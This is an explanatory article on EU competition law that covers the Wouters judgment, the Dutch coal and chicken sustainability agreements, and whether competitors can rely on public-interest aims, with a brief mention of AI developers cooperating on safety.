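# Sustainability agreements, the Wouters judgment and cooperation on AI safety in EU competition law

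## What did the Wouters judgment decide?

Competition law in the European Union (EU) rests on the idea that each company decides for itself what to make, how to make it and what to charge. Competitors who decide these things together usually break the law, but some have reasons that many people would support. Food companies may want to agree on better treatment of animals, and clothing brands on living wages in the factories that supply them. An agreement with an environmental or social aim like these is called a sustainability agreement. The same law applies to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) who want an AI safety agreement, meaning an agreement to reduce the risks from their systems. This could be anything from shared tests to a joint pause.

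Both groups turn to *Wouters* (2002), in which the European Court of Justice ruled on whether lawyers in the Netherlands could go into partnership with accountants. The Court found that the Dutch rule against such partnerships restricted competition, but did not break the ban on restricting competition because of the public purpose behind it. The Wouters route is the argument, developed from this ruling, that a restriction falls outside the ban altogether, and so needs no exemption, if it is inherent in a legitimate public aim and proportionate to it.

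### The ban and the exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between undertakings that may affect trade between member states and that have the restriction of competition as their object or effect. An undertaking is any entity that carries on an economic activity, so a self-employed lawyer counts as much as a carmaker. The ban also covers decisions by associations of undertakings, such as a trade body's rules for its members, and looser coordination without a contract. Its examples include fixing prices, sharing markets, and limiting production, technical development or investment. A forbidden agreement is void. (The article has changed its number twice, and older documents call it Article 85 or Article 81.)

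Whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect determines what must be proved. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. The European Commission is the EU's executive and also enforces its competition law. For agreements between competitors, its *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004) class price fixing, limits on output and the sharing of markets or customers as restrictions by object. A milder agreement is at most a restriction by effect, which is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition in practice. Showing this requires analysing how much market power the companies have and whether prices, output, quality, variety or innovation will probably suffer noticeably.

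An agreement that does restrict competition can still be lawful under Article 101(3), if it meets four conditions together:

- It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the resulting benefit.
- It imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to these gains.
- It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

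In principle, even a restriction by object can qualify. The European Commission expects that a price-fixing cartel will generally not qualify, since it moves money from buyers to sellers and creates nothing in return.

Most of the dispute over sustainability concerns the fair share condition. The Commission defines consumers as the companies' customers and everyone further down the chain who buys or uses the product. As a group, they must end up no worse off than without the agreement. If the price rises, better quality or some other benefit must fully make up for it. Gains in one market do not normally offset losses in another, unless substantially the same people gain and lose. Under the guidelines, other goals in the EU treaties count only so far as they fit within one of the four conditions. All this is the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the courts.

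Under Article 2 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), whoever alleges a breach of Article 101(1) must prove it, and a company that claims the exemption must prove that it meets the conditions. According to Kalintiri, in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden in Article 101 TFEU Cases*, this was the first explicit rule on the burden of proof. Article 2 does not mention the conditions of the Wouters route, which comes entirely from case law and is not in the treaty either.

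### The lawyers and the accountants

In 1991 J.C.J. Wouters, a member of the Amsterdam Bar, became a partner in the tax consultancy of Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest accountancy firms. Late in 1994 he told the supervisory board of the Rotterdam Bar that he planned to practise law in Rotterdam under the Arthur Andersen name. The board refused to allow it because Arthur Andersen's tax consultants were in partnership with its accountants, and a regulation that the Dutch Bar had adopted in 1993 prohibited lawyers from entering partnerships with accountants. A second lawyer, J.W. Savelbergh, wanted to join Price Waterhouse and was also refused.

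Lawyers could form partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents, so the two men suspected a commercial motive for excluding accountants. They said the Bar had tightened its rules in 1991, when it first received a request involving an accountant, because the accountancy firms had grown so large. The head of the Bar had compared such a partnership to "the marriage of a mouse and an elephant". An Amsterdam court dismissed their case, holding that competition law did not apply to the Bar because it was a public body that parliament had set up to serve a public interest. On appeal, the Dutch Council of State referred nine questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

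The European Court of Justice disagreed with the Amsterdam court about the status of the Bar. Lawyers sell services for a fee and bear their own losses, so they are undertakings. The Bar was an association of undertakings because its governing bodies consisted only of lawyers elected by other lawyers, and the statute required only that their rules serve the "proper practice of the profession". If the Dutch state had defined the public-interest criteria and essential principles for the Bar's rules, and kept the final decision for itself, the rules would have been state measures, outside the provisions that apply to companies. This alternative is a safe way to organise cooperation in the public interest, but it requires a government willing to use it.

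The Court then considered whether the ban restricted competition. It prevented lawyers and accountants from forming joint firms that could have offered clients most of the services a business needs, perhaps at lower cost. The Luxembourg government replied that the ban protected competition, since without it a few international firms might take over the legal market. The Court saw some force in this argument because five firms controlled accountancy. But the Bar had prohibited every such partnership, whatever the size of the firms, and less extreme measures could have preserved enough competition. The Court therefore found that the regulation restricted competition.

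The judges stayed within the first paragraph, although a reader of the treaty would expect them to turn to the exemption at this point. They wrote that not every agreement that limits the parties' freedom falls under the ban, and then set out a test.

A court must first look at the context in which the association made its rule and at the rule's aim. In Wouters, the aim was to guarantee the integrity and experience of lawyers, for the sake of their clients and the sound administration of justice. Dutch law had made the Bar responsible for the proper practice of the profession, and lawyers' core duties were to act independently, avoid conflicts of interest and observe strict secrecy.

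The court must then ask whether the restrictive effects are "inherent in the pursuit of those objectives". In this case the answer depended on the work of accountants, who certify a company's accounts for outsiders who rely on them and who, in the Netherlands, had no duty of secrecy comparable to a lawyer's. A lawyer whose organisation also certifies the results of a client's transactions may no longer be able to advise that client independently and in confidence. The rule pursued its aim by keeping the two professions separate, so the loss of joint firms was inherent in it.

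Finally, the Court asked whether the effects went beyond what was necessary. This was a proportionality test, although the Court did not yet use that word in stating it. The Court held that, given how Dutch law treated the two professions, the Bar was entitled to think that nothing less would work. It reached this view even though some member states allowed partnerships of lawyers and accountants and their legal systems still functioned, which looks like good evidence that a milder rule would have been enough. The Court required only that the Bar "could reasonably have considered" its regulation necessary, which is a generous standard. Earlier in the judgment, it had found that less extreme measures were available to keep the legal market competitive, but it deferred to the Bar on whether any were available to keep lawyers independent.

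The regulation therefore did not infringe the ban, and the Court did not consider the four conditions for an exemption. It also did not calculate whether clients gained more from independent lawyers than they lost by not having the joint firm.

### The swimmers

The Dutch Bar had a statute behind it. Four years later the Court applied the test to a body without one.

David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen finished first and second in a long-distance swimming World Cup event in Brazil in January 1999, and then tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid. The human body makes a little of it, so the International Olympic Committee's rules treated a man's sample as doping only above 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. The swimmers had 9.7 and 3.9. They were suspended for four years, but an arbitration court later cut this to two after experiments showed that eating boar meat could push the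 body's own production over the limit. The swimmers complained to the Commission that the limit was an unlawful arrangement between the Olympic Committee and its accredited laboratories. The Commission rejected the complaint, and a lower EU court upheld the rejection, holding that purely sporting rules lie outside competition law.

On appeal, in *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the European Court of Justice rejected that ground, holding that a rule does not escape the treaty merely because it is about sport. The court then repeated the *Wouters* test and added explicitly that the restrictive effects must be proportionate to the aims. The aim was fair sport, which included equal chances and the athletes' health. Penalties were inherent in that aim because a doping ban needs them to be effective. But the rules could still be excessive if they defined doping too broadly or punished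 it too harshly.

To assess the limit, the Court looked at the science of the time. Average natural production in the published studies was 20 times lower than the limit, and the highest recorded value was nearly a third below it. The swimmers had not proposed another limit or argued that the penalties were too severe, and they lost the case.

### A different doctrine with a similar name

Lawyers often describe *Wouters* in terms of ancillary restraints. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football*, for example, treats it as the origin of the "ancillary restraints" doctrine. *Wouters* and that doctrine are related, but they concern different questions.

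An ancillary restraint is a restriction objectively necessary to a wider transaction that is itself lawful, and a court judges the two together. For example, the European Commission says that if a franchise does not itself restrict competition, neither do the obligations that protect its uniformity and reputation. The Commission also let the partners in TPS, a pay-television venture, agree to stay out of rival satellite ventures for three years, because the investment was heavy and the market was new. The test is whether the main deal would be difficult or impossible without the restriction, and it does not involve weighing benefits against harms.

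The ban on partnerships in *Wouters* was the entire measure, with no main deal behind it, and it served a public aim. Sustainability agreements often have the same structure. When competitors jointly stop selling a polluting product, the restriction is seldom ancillary to a lawful transaction, so they need either the *Wouters* route or the exemption.

*Meca-Medina* is harder to classify. Janssen and Kloosterhuis, in *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?* (2016), put it closer to commercial ancillary restraints, because the judges looked to the interests of sport itself and cited an earlier case about a Danish farmers' cooperative. The citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Wouters* also relies on that case on necessity.

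### Why the paragraph matters

Suppose the makers of outdoor paint agree to give up a solvent that poisons rivers. Each tin then costs €3 more. Buyers, who mostly live away from the rivers, value the cleaner water at €1 a tin, while people along the rivers gain €5 for every tin sold. Society gains €3 a tin overall. The agreement still fails to qualify for the exemption, at least on the Commission's 2004 reading, because buyers pay €3 more and get only €1 of benefit. Cleaner rivers are a collective benefit, meaning one that reaches a wider group than the product's buyers. The share that goes to people who buy no paint does not count. The companies would also have to prove their figures.

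Under Wouters, the questions would be whether clean rivers are the right kind of aim, whether the restriction is inherent in pursuing it, and whether the paint makers went further than necessary. The buyers would have no claim to compensation, and the €5 could count because it is the point of the agreement.

It is less clear who would have to prove all this. The companies could argue that an agreement that meets the *Wouters* test is not an infringement, and that the authority has to prove infringement. The authority could answer that companies relying on a public aim should provide evidence for it. The swimmers' failure to show that the limit was excessive does not settle the question, because they were challenging a Commission decision and had to show a manifest error in it.

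*Wouters* may also help the paint makers less than they would hope. Janssen and Kloosterhuis think that much of the case would have fitted the exemption. (Kloosterhuis worked at the Dutch competition authority but wrote in a personal capacity.) Clients cannot easily judge a lawyer's work, so without rules on quality, cheap and bad service may drive out good. Clients themselves benefit from rules that prevent this. The sound administration of justice is harder to fit under the exemption, since it benefits people who never hire a lawyer. For that part, they rely on the statute that had given the Bar its task. Other scholars, including Giorgio Monti, read the judgment more broadly, as leaving general room for public policy.

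Paint makers have no such statute. In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the guidance on agreements between competitors, the Commission says that companies cannot use the test for environmental aims on their own initiative, as the law firm Luther's *Sustainability* (2023) explains. Judges have since returned to the test, notably in the European Court of Justice's *European Superleague Company* (2023). It remains to ask what this implies for AI developers, whose proposals of September 2026 would have competitors cooperate on safety, for the benefit of many people who are not their customers.

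## Why did the Dutch coal and chicken agreements fail?

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition authority, estimated how much more people would pay for electricity or chicken under the agreements and what the benefits were worth to those same people. In both cases the extra cost was much larger, so the agreements did not qualify for the exemption. Companies that expect to fail this comparison have a reason to look for a way around it, and the Wouters route does not include it.

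The exemption had looked more promising in 2000, when the European Commission used it to approve an agreement on washing machines.

### Washing machines that use less electricity

In 1997, EU energy labels graded washing machines from A, the most efficient, to G. That year the manufacturers' association CECED notified the Commission of an agreement to stop making and importing nearly all machines in classes D to G. The participating companies came to hold about 95% of the market. The Commission concluded that the agreement had the object of restricting competition, because manufacturers could no longer compete across the whole range and buyers lost the less efficient models, which tended to be cheaper.

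The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), cited here in Spanish, sets out the reasoning. Bringing a machine up to class C added between €6.30 and €60 to its production cost, and lower electricity bills would repay the buyer's extra outlay in 9 to 40 months. The Commission also valued the pollution that power stations would no longer cause, at €41 to €61 a tonne for carbon dioxide and €4,000 to €7,000 a tonne for sulphur dioxide. It calculated that society as a whole would gain more than seven times what buyers paid extra. It wrote that these gains would give users a fair share of the benefits even if the buyers of washing machines had no individual benefit.

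Read literally, the Commission's remark in CECED lets companies count collective benefits in full. But the remark made no difference to the outcome, because buyers got their money back in little more than three years at worst. CECED is therefore weak authority for an agreement that leaves buyers with a net loss.

The Commission also thought that simply informing buyers better would not have been enough. The label already showed how efficient each machine was, and buyers still ignored the cost of pollution to others when choosing one. In the chicken case, ACM later took nearly the opposite view of whether better information would be enough.

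### The narrower test of 2004

The Commission's 2004 guidelines left little room for that remark about society's gains, because they normally count only benefits to consumers in the affected market. The Commission added that harms and benefits are balanced "exclusively within the framework" of the exemption, so public benefits cannot be weighed under Article 101(1). One example in the guidelines comes close to an exception. A ban on selling a dangerous product to certain users may fall outside Article 101(1) if safety or health objectively requires it. However, that ban binds distributors and is not an agreement between competitors.

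The procedure also changed in 2004. CECED had asked for approval and received a decision. Since then, an agreement that meets the four conditions has been valid without a prior decision. This saves paperwork, but companies must assess for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions, and they bear the risk of getting it wrong. The Dutch electricity producers wanted ACM's opinion before going ahead.

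### Five coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed an Energy Agreement to make the country's energy supply more sustainable. Under it, four electricity producers would close five coal plants from the 1980s, three at the start of 2016 and two in mid-2017. The plants made up about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. Energie-Nederland, the producers' association, asked ACM whether the plan was lawful. ACM answered in *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*, which was an opinion, not a formal ruling.

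Closing the plants would raise prices because the cheapest power stations run first, and without these five, more expensive ones would start up sooner. The producers objected that they competed in a north-west European market, where they held only 7%, and that the Netherlands had too much capacity anyway. ACM still considered the market national. It also had a forecast by the energy research centre ECN that included the spare capacity and imports and still showed wholesale prices rising by 0.9% on average between 2016 and 2021. That would cost Dutch electricity users a total of €75 million a year.

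Against this ACM set the value of cleaner air:

| Pollutant | Yearly saving | Value per kilo | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine dust | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Total | | | €29.3 million |

ACM rounded the total to €30 million, which meant the agreement would have left electricity users €45 million a year worse off. The values per kilo are shadow prices, which economists use for things that have no market price. Nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide were subject to national ceilings, so ACM valued reductions in them at what the country would save on other measures to stay below those ceilings. Fine dust had no ceiling, so ACM used an estimate of the damage to health. Nearly everyone who breathes Dutch air also pays for Dutch electricity, so ACM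 could count cleaner air as a benefit under the ordinary reading of the fair share condition.

The table omits by far the largest saving, a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of 4.7 million tonnes a year from the closures. Power stations fall under the EU's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and requires an allowance for every tonne. The producers would have needed fewer allowances, but other companies would have used the spare ones, so ACM assumed that emissions elsewhere would rise by the same amount.

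There was still some benefit, because those other companies would spend less on reducing their own emissions. ACM had counted this kind of saving for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide. It gave the saving little weight for carbon, because the benefit was spread over every country in the trading system and hardly reached Dutch electricity users. ACM therefore excluded carbon partly because of the emissions cap and partly because of the fair share condition.

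This decided the result, because a value of about €10 per tonne of carbon would have closed the €45 million gap. At the €41 to €61 that the Commission had used for washing machines, the carbon savings would have been worth between €190 million and €290 million a year. The comparison is a little unfair to ACM, since the trading system did not yet exist in 2000 and the Commission could assume that lower electricity use meant lower emissions. The Wouters route would probably not have saved the plan either, because the closures achieve little for the climate if other companies emit what the coal plants no longer do.

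Energie-Nederland and its consultants, Ecorys, disputed the figures. The producers said they would invest in offshore wind only if the coal closures went ahead. Ecorys argued that higher electricity prices would make wind and solar power less dependent on subsidies, which would save the state €18 million a year. ACM saw no direct causal link and pointed out that €18 million would not have closed the gap. Another argument was that cheaper allowances might lead the EU to issue fewer of them in the next trading period. ACM found this too uncertain to count.

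Forecasts of fuel prices and of when the plants would have closed without an agreement were also disputed. ACM accepted that such forecasts could be wrong in either direction, but it would not interpret them in the companies' favour, because the companies had the burden of proof.

The opinion drew much public criticism. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, ACM board member Henk Don replied that the authority had assessed only whether the buyers who paid for the closures would get enough in return, not whether closing the plants was socially desirable. Without strict conditions, Don argued, producers could choose a public interest for themselves and harm their customers in its name. Weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains is a political decision, which the government can make through legislation. ACM later loosened its approach,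 but its 2013 opinion faithfully applied the Commission's guidelines. *Competition Law and Environmental Protection* (Kloosterhuis and Mulder, 2015), by two economists who had worked on such questions at ACM, uses the coal plan to analyse how environmental benefits can fit into the exemption.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013 Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a new minimum standard for chicken, called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". From 2020 the supermarkets would sell only chicken that met it. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would have six hours of unbroken darkness instead of four, and some straw and grain to keep them occupied. Farmers would also reduce ammonia, dust and antibiotics. The agreement did not cover butchers, market stalls or exports, but the supermarkets sold about 95% of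 the chicken that Dutch consumers bought.

ACM analysed this agreement to show companies how to carry out the test themselves, and announced its conclusion in January 2015. The figures came from *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014), a study by ACM's economists and CentERdata, a research institute at Tilburg University.

Mulder and colleagues took their cost estimate from Peter van Horne, a poultry economist, who had calculated that the standard would add 22.2 cents to the cost of each kilo of live chicken. Only 16% of a live bird becomes fillet, and the calculation put the entire cost on the fillet, which gives 22.2 cents ÷ 0.16, or about €1.39 a kilo. Dividing that by the supermarkets' 95% share of the market gives €1.46. Mulder and colleagues assumed that shoppers would pay all of this.

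The benefits were harder to measure because improvements such as two fewer chickens per square metre are not sold separately. The researchers therefore estimated willingness to pay, the most that people would pay for an improvement. Members of 1,603 households each answered 15 questions. Each question described two kinds of chicken with different prices and living conditions, and people could choose one or neither. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate from the answers how strongly each feature influenced the choice, then divided this by the influence of the price to get the feature's value in euros.

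Per half kilo of fillet, an extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents and one bird fewer per square metre 11.2 cents. The Chicken of Tomorrow offered five more days and two fewer birds:

5 × 2.3 + 2 × 11.2 ≈ 34 cents per half kilo, or 68 cents per kilo

Lower emissions of ammonia and dust, also valued at shadow prices, added 14 cents. The antibiotics target added nothing because farms had already gone below it. The benefits totalled 82 cents, so shoppers would still lose 64 cents on every kilo.

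Mulder and colleagues repeated the calculation with other estimates of the welfare benefit. Making people choose one of the two chickens raised the estimate to 92 cents. Asking them directly what they would pay gave 77 cents, or 25 cents if answers of zero were included. Shoppers were worse off under every estimate, by between 40 cents and €1.07 a kilo.

These variations did not test one assumption that could have changed the result. One feature in the survey was whether the free market, the government or "collective agreements" watched over animal welfare. The questionnaire described collective agreements as market-wide agreements between supermarkets and farmers on how the meat must be produced, which is a fair description of the Chicken of Tomorrow. Compared with a free market, people valued collective agreements at 71 cents per half kilo and government regulation at 57 cents. But Mulder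 and colleagues assumed that the Chicken of Tomorrow changed what supermarkets bought and not how welfare was supervised. They entered both the ordinary and the new chicken under government regulation, so the calculation left out the extra value people placed on collective agreements.

If the new chicken is entered under collective agreements instead, the benefit rises from 82 cents to €1.10 a kilo, which is still too little. If the ordinary chicken is also counted as a product of the free market, the benefit rises to €2.24 and the agreement passes. ACM's starting point is more realistic than this last one, since the law already set minimum welfare standards. Still, the conclusion was less secure than four negative results make it look.

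### Who goes first?

The supermarkets' main defence was the first-mover disadvantage. A company that switches alone to a better but more expensive product loses customers to its rivals, so each company waits for the others, even if all of them would like to change. Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen* reported that Marc Janssen of the supermarkets' trade association told the Dutch parliament that the sector had to act together for this reason.

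ACM did not accept this, although it said it had not analysed the point in depth. Supermarkets had sold chicken with welfare labels for years and used it to compete with one another. ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that "much can still be gained by providing better information".

The economist Jan Peter van der Veer argues in *Valuing Sustainability* (2015) that the success of organic chicken does not show that a supermarket could safely drop its cheapest chicken. Organic chicken appeals to people who care less about price, but most of the chicken that shops sell is the cheapest kind, and they compete fiercely on its price. ACM's own survey lends this some support, as it found that people would pay 75 cents more per half kilo if many others bought the same type of chicken. Mulder and colleagues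 suggest this is because a shopper who pays for animal welfare when others don't changes almost nothing.

Van der Veer has the better argument in principle, but events supported ACM. Some years later, ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable without any anticompetitive* reported that almost all supermarket chicken exceeded the planned standard, although the agreement had never taken effect.

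The agreement would have failed even with a proven first-mover disadvantage. Such a disadvantage helps to show that companies need to act together, and therefore that the restriction is indispensable, but it does not increase the benefits, which ACM had already found too small.

### Was willingness to pay the right measure?

Van Horne, speaking to the same members of parliament as Janssen, objected that the €1.46 was an extra cost to supermarkets, which they might not pass on in full, and that ACM was wrong to put all of it on the fillet. This objection is serious because fillet buyers, with benefits of 82 cents, would have broken even if they had borne 56% of the cost. Buyers of other parts of the chicken might have paid the rest, but ACM had not measured what better welfare was worth to them.

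Van Horne also thought that shoppers knew too little to judge the improvements, and that experts at Wageningen University were much more positive. But Mulder and colleagues heard from Wageningen that the new chickens would probably have as many leg problems and wounds as ordinary ones, or slightly fewer. The campaign groups Wakker Dier and Foodwatch also saw little improvement and called the plan greenwashing.

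A more general problem with asking people what they would pay is that they don't have to pay it. In the survey, people were willing to pay almost €12 a kilo extra for chicken with one star under the Better Life welfare label. Shops charged about €3 extra, and few people bought it. ACM concluded that shops explained the label badly, but an equally good explanation is that people overstated what they would pay. Mulder and colleagues had reminded respondents of their household budgets, and argued that any remaining exaggeration would cancel out when comparing two kinds of chicken. But the €12 also comes from comparing two kinds of chicken, so the exaggeration may not have cancelled out. If people exaggerated, the 68 cents is probably too high as well, and the agreement fails by a wider margin.

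Other critics rejected willingness to pay as the measure. Anna Gerbrandy, a professor of competition law, said that ACM paid too much attention to euros and too little to health, animal welfare and the environment, according to Pluimveeweb's *Natuur & Milieu*. ACM's calculation did count the chickens' welfare, but only as far as shoppers would pay for it. Van der Veer pointed out that this favours well-known causes. Dutch shoppers had heard a great deal about chicken farming, but they might be unwilling to pay anything to address an equally serious problem that was less visible.

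People may also want something as citizens that they do not pay for as shoppers. In NL Times' *Survey* (2015), 65% of the Dutch supported the chicken agreement and 52% thought that sustainability and animal welfare should matter more than low prices. An environmental group that backed the agreement commissioned the poll, and respondents did not have to choose between products at given prices. Even so, a majority of voters can reasonably want a rule that makes everyone's chicken more expensive, even if each of them buys the cheap kind while it is available.

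Don told critics of the coal opinion that parliament can pass a law if that is what voters want, and the same answer applies here. Wakker Dier and Foodwatch wanted such a law. Eric Hubers of the farmers' organisation LTO warned parliament that stricter Dutch rules would close Dutch farms and move production abroad. In Pluimveeweb's *‘ACM werkt verduurzaming tegen’*, organisations behind the agreement complained that the alternatives to joint action were unworkable legislation or waiting years until every consumer asked for sustainable food.

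Under Wouters, the parties to the chicken agreement would not have needed the survey of shoppers, but they would still have faced the question of whether supermarkets had to take ordinary chicken off the shelves. ACM had already said that removing it went too far.

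## Can companies rely on Wouters for environmental aims?

The Court of Justice has never applied *Wouters* to an agreement with an environmental aim, so the answer is uncertain. However, its judgments on football, ice skating and lawyers' fees have settled several points that scholars had disputed for years. Since December 2023, companies cannot use the *Wouters* route for a restriction by object. In 2026 the Court held that a body can use the route without a public mandate, and that the route can also cover an agreement that companies make with their association. These rulings leave room for some sustainability agreements, but not for price fixing with a green purpose. The companies must prove that they meet every condition.

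### The argument from the Treaties

*Wouters* requires a legitimate aim in the public interest, but the Court has never listed the aims that qualify. Those who favour applying it to environmental aims cite Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires environmental protection to be "integrated into the definition and implementation of the Union's policies and activities", including competition policy. Nowag, in *Competition Law's Sustainability Gap?*, treats this duty as part of the constitutional framework around competition law. Holmes (2023), in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law*, draws on the Treaties to argue that competition law need not hinder companies that cooperate against climate change.

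Monti and Mulder (2017), in *Escaping the clutches of EU competition law*, compared Dutch efforts to encourage private sustainability initiatives with the Court's case law. (Jotte Mulder, a lawyer, is not the Mulder of the chicken study.) They concluded that both ACM and the Commission took too narrow a view of what companies could lawfully do together, but they also called the case law ambiguous and inconsistent. This is a large concession from supporters of the Wouters route, because a company that relies on it bears the risk of being wrong.

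Monti later found a new argument in the Super League judgment of December 2023. The Court held there that the Treaty's article on sport is not a "cross-cutting provision", so judges need not integrate its goals into competition law. In *EU competition law after the Grand Chamber's December 2023 sports trilogy*, Monti (2024) infers that judges must integrate the goals of provisions that are cross-cutting, including Article 11.

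It is harder to say what integration would change. Monti imagines competitors whose agreement reduces emissions but also restricts competition. Article 101 forbids agreements that are "incompatible with the internal market". If the environment counts as much as competition in the internal market, an agreement that helps the environment more than it harms competition would not infringe Article 101, provided no milder measure would do. Monti suspects that this is too strong even for scholars who want authorities to take account of sustainability. A weaker version would count the environmental benefit only under the exemption. But then integrating a goal would differ little from taking it into account, which is the phrase the Treaty uses for other goals. Monti concludes that integration, if it means anything, must change how judges understand competition itself. Suzanne Kingston, whose work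 Monti cites on this puzzle, has likewise argued that competition policy is not exempt from the duty to integrate environmental protection.

The inference from the sports article is weak, because the Court did not explain what judges must do with Article 11 when it said what they need not do with the sports article. Article 11 is also addressed to the EU's own policies, so it gives paint makers no right to restrict competition. But it does help them show a legitimate aim, which is one part of the *Wouters* test. A court could hardly deny that clean rivers are a legitimate aim when the Treaty requires every EU policy to protect the environment.

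Some supporters would go further and take environmental agreements out of Article 101 without any test of necessity. The model is *Albany International* (1999), in which the Court held that collective agreements between employers and workers on working conditions fall outside the ban because of their nature and purpose. Collective bargaining remains the only example of such an exclusion. Wolters Kluwer's *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements*, a blog post on three opinions from 2025, discusses whether Article 11 could support a similar one. The post adds that proportionality should probably apply there too, which would make the exclusion look much like *Wouters*.

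### Companies or parliaments?

In *Strict competition enforcement and welfare*, Edith Loozen (2019) rejects all four of the arguments she examines for reading Article 101 more flexibly in the interest of sustainability, including the one from legitimate aims. Loozen argues that if the rules on pollution or animal welfare are too weak, the state should correct them. Loozen (2022) also called green antitrust "a no-go" in a presentation that the Swedish Competition Authority published.

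Loozen argues that because a market consists of voluntary exchanges, the law should protect competition on every product feature that public rules do not already govern. On this view, paint makers should compete over whether their paint contains the solvent until the law bans it. Loozen finds this principle in the last condition of the exemption, which does not allow companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. *EU Antitrust in Support of the Green Deal* criticises later proposals by ACM and the Commission to read the exemption more generously on the same grounds.

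Loozen's position goes too far as a description of the law, because in *Wouters* itself the Court accepted a rule that ended one form of competition between law firms. It is stronger as a view of what the law ought to be. Galli and Santoni (2026) point out that a company risks liability if it agrees with competitors to phase out a harmful input, but generally not if it undercuts greener rivals with a dirtier product. This explains why companies want to act together, but it does not show that they, rather than a parliament, should decide which harms to stop and what buyers should pay for it.

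Advocate General Emiliou tried to address this concern in May 2025. An Advocate General advises the Court on how to decide a case, but the judges may disagree. The *Justifications* post explains that Emiliou would let a body rely on *Wouters* only if public authorities had given it the task or had at least acknowledged and accepted its self-regulation. The aim would have to deserve protection under EU law, and the rule would have to relate closely to the body's core activity. The people affected should have a real say in drafting the rule.

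These limits would exclude less than they appear to. Emiliou accepted that "simple tolerance" by the authorities could be enough, so their silence could satisfy that condition, which therefore excludes very little. On the core activity, Emiliou thought that FIFA, the world football federation, could protect young players but perhaps not the environment. The post argues against this, giving the example of the International Skating Union, which could reasonably refuse to allow skating in a desert because of the energy needed to keep the ice frozen. In any case, this limit would hardly restrict the paint makers, since what goes into paint is their core activity.

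Opponents also worry about legal certainty. The Court had applied the test in only six rulings before December 2023, according to *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, another blog post, published by Wolters Kluwer and written by a lawyer who had represented the complainants in the skating case. The exemption is hardly more predictable, though, because the result can depend on a survey estimate of what an extra day of a chicken's life is worth. *Wouters* requires no such estimate, but it is unclear which aims and companies qualify, and only more judgments can reduce that uncertainty.

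Another objection is that *Wouters* would make the exemption redundant, because few companies will use it if they can avoid the fair share condition by arguing that their agreement never fell under the ban. Monti answers that the two routes serve different purposes. In the Super League judgment, the Court described the first condition of the exemption in terms of genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains, and required a benefit for every group of users that the agreement affects. On that reading, non-economic aims cannot justify an exemption, so relying on *Wouters* for them would not make the exemption redundant.

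Emiliou, by contrast, read "economic progress" in the exemption to include non-economic benefits, if they have tangible effects on the market concerned or a closely connected one. He did so in his opinion on FIFA's rules for agents. The *Justifications* post notes that this reading would make *Wouters* largely redundant. The post takes an even more generous view of the fair share. In its example, an agreement reduces pollution by €100 million a year, while 500,000 buyers each pay €5 more for something they value at €4. Together the buyers lose €500,000, which the post considers probably fair. If the courts agreed, many companies would not need *Wouters*, but the post's view is difficult to reconcile with the Court's requirement of a benefit for every group.

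### Must the body have a public mandate?

Unlike the Dutch Bar, ordinary competitors have no statutory power to regulate, so some lawyers concluded that *Wouters* does not cover them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice raised the point when it referred a football case to the EU Court of Justice, observing that the EU court had applied the exception only to professional bodies with express regulatory powers and to sports organisations governing their own competitions.

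*ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* concerned the rules of the German football federation, the DFB. The rules required players' agents to register and clubs to disclose what they paid agents, and prohibited agents from taking a share of a club's future transfer income. The agents, who are not members of the federation, sued. The Court ruled on 9 July 2026.

The Court disagreed with the German judges about the effect of a public mandate. As it had already indicated in 2002, rules that a body makes with state power and under state control fall outside competition law altogether, so they do not need the exception. The German government confirmed at the hearing that parliament had given the DFB no such power. The Court nevertheless held that the exception could apply to the DFB's rules, even though they also affected people outside the federation.

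That resolves the objection in its simple form. In its answer, the Court required that the rules not restrict competition by object, pursue a legitimate public aim, and be proportionate to that aim. It did not include Emiliou's condition that public authorities acknowledge the body. But it stressed that clubs, players and agents depend on one another to make football work, so a future court could still ask how closely an aim relates to the field a body governs.

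A narrower objection is that *Wouters* covers only the rules of an association, not agreements between companies. The Commission and the Portuguese competition authority took this view in *CD Tondela and Others* (2026). In April 2020, with the football season suspended, the clubs in Portugal's top division met with the president of their league and agreed not to hire any player who broke off a contract by citing difficulties caused by the pandemic. Most second-division clubs joined the next day. The Court noted that the clubs had made this agreement themselves, with the league's apparent support. It held that *Wouters* can apply whenever an association and its member companies coordinate, whatever form the coordination takes.

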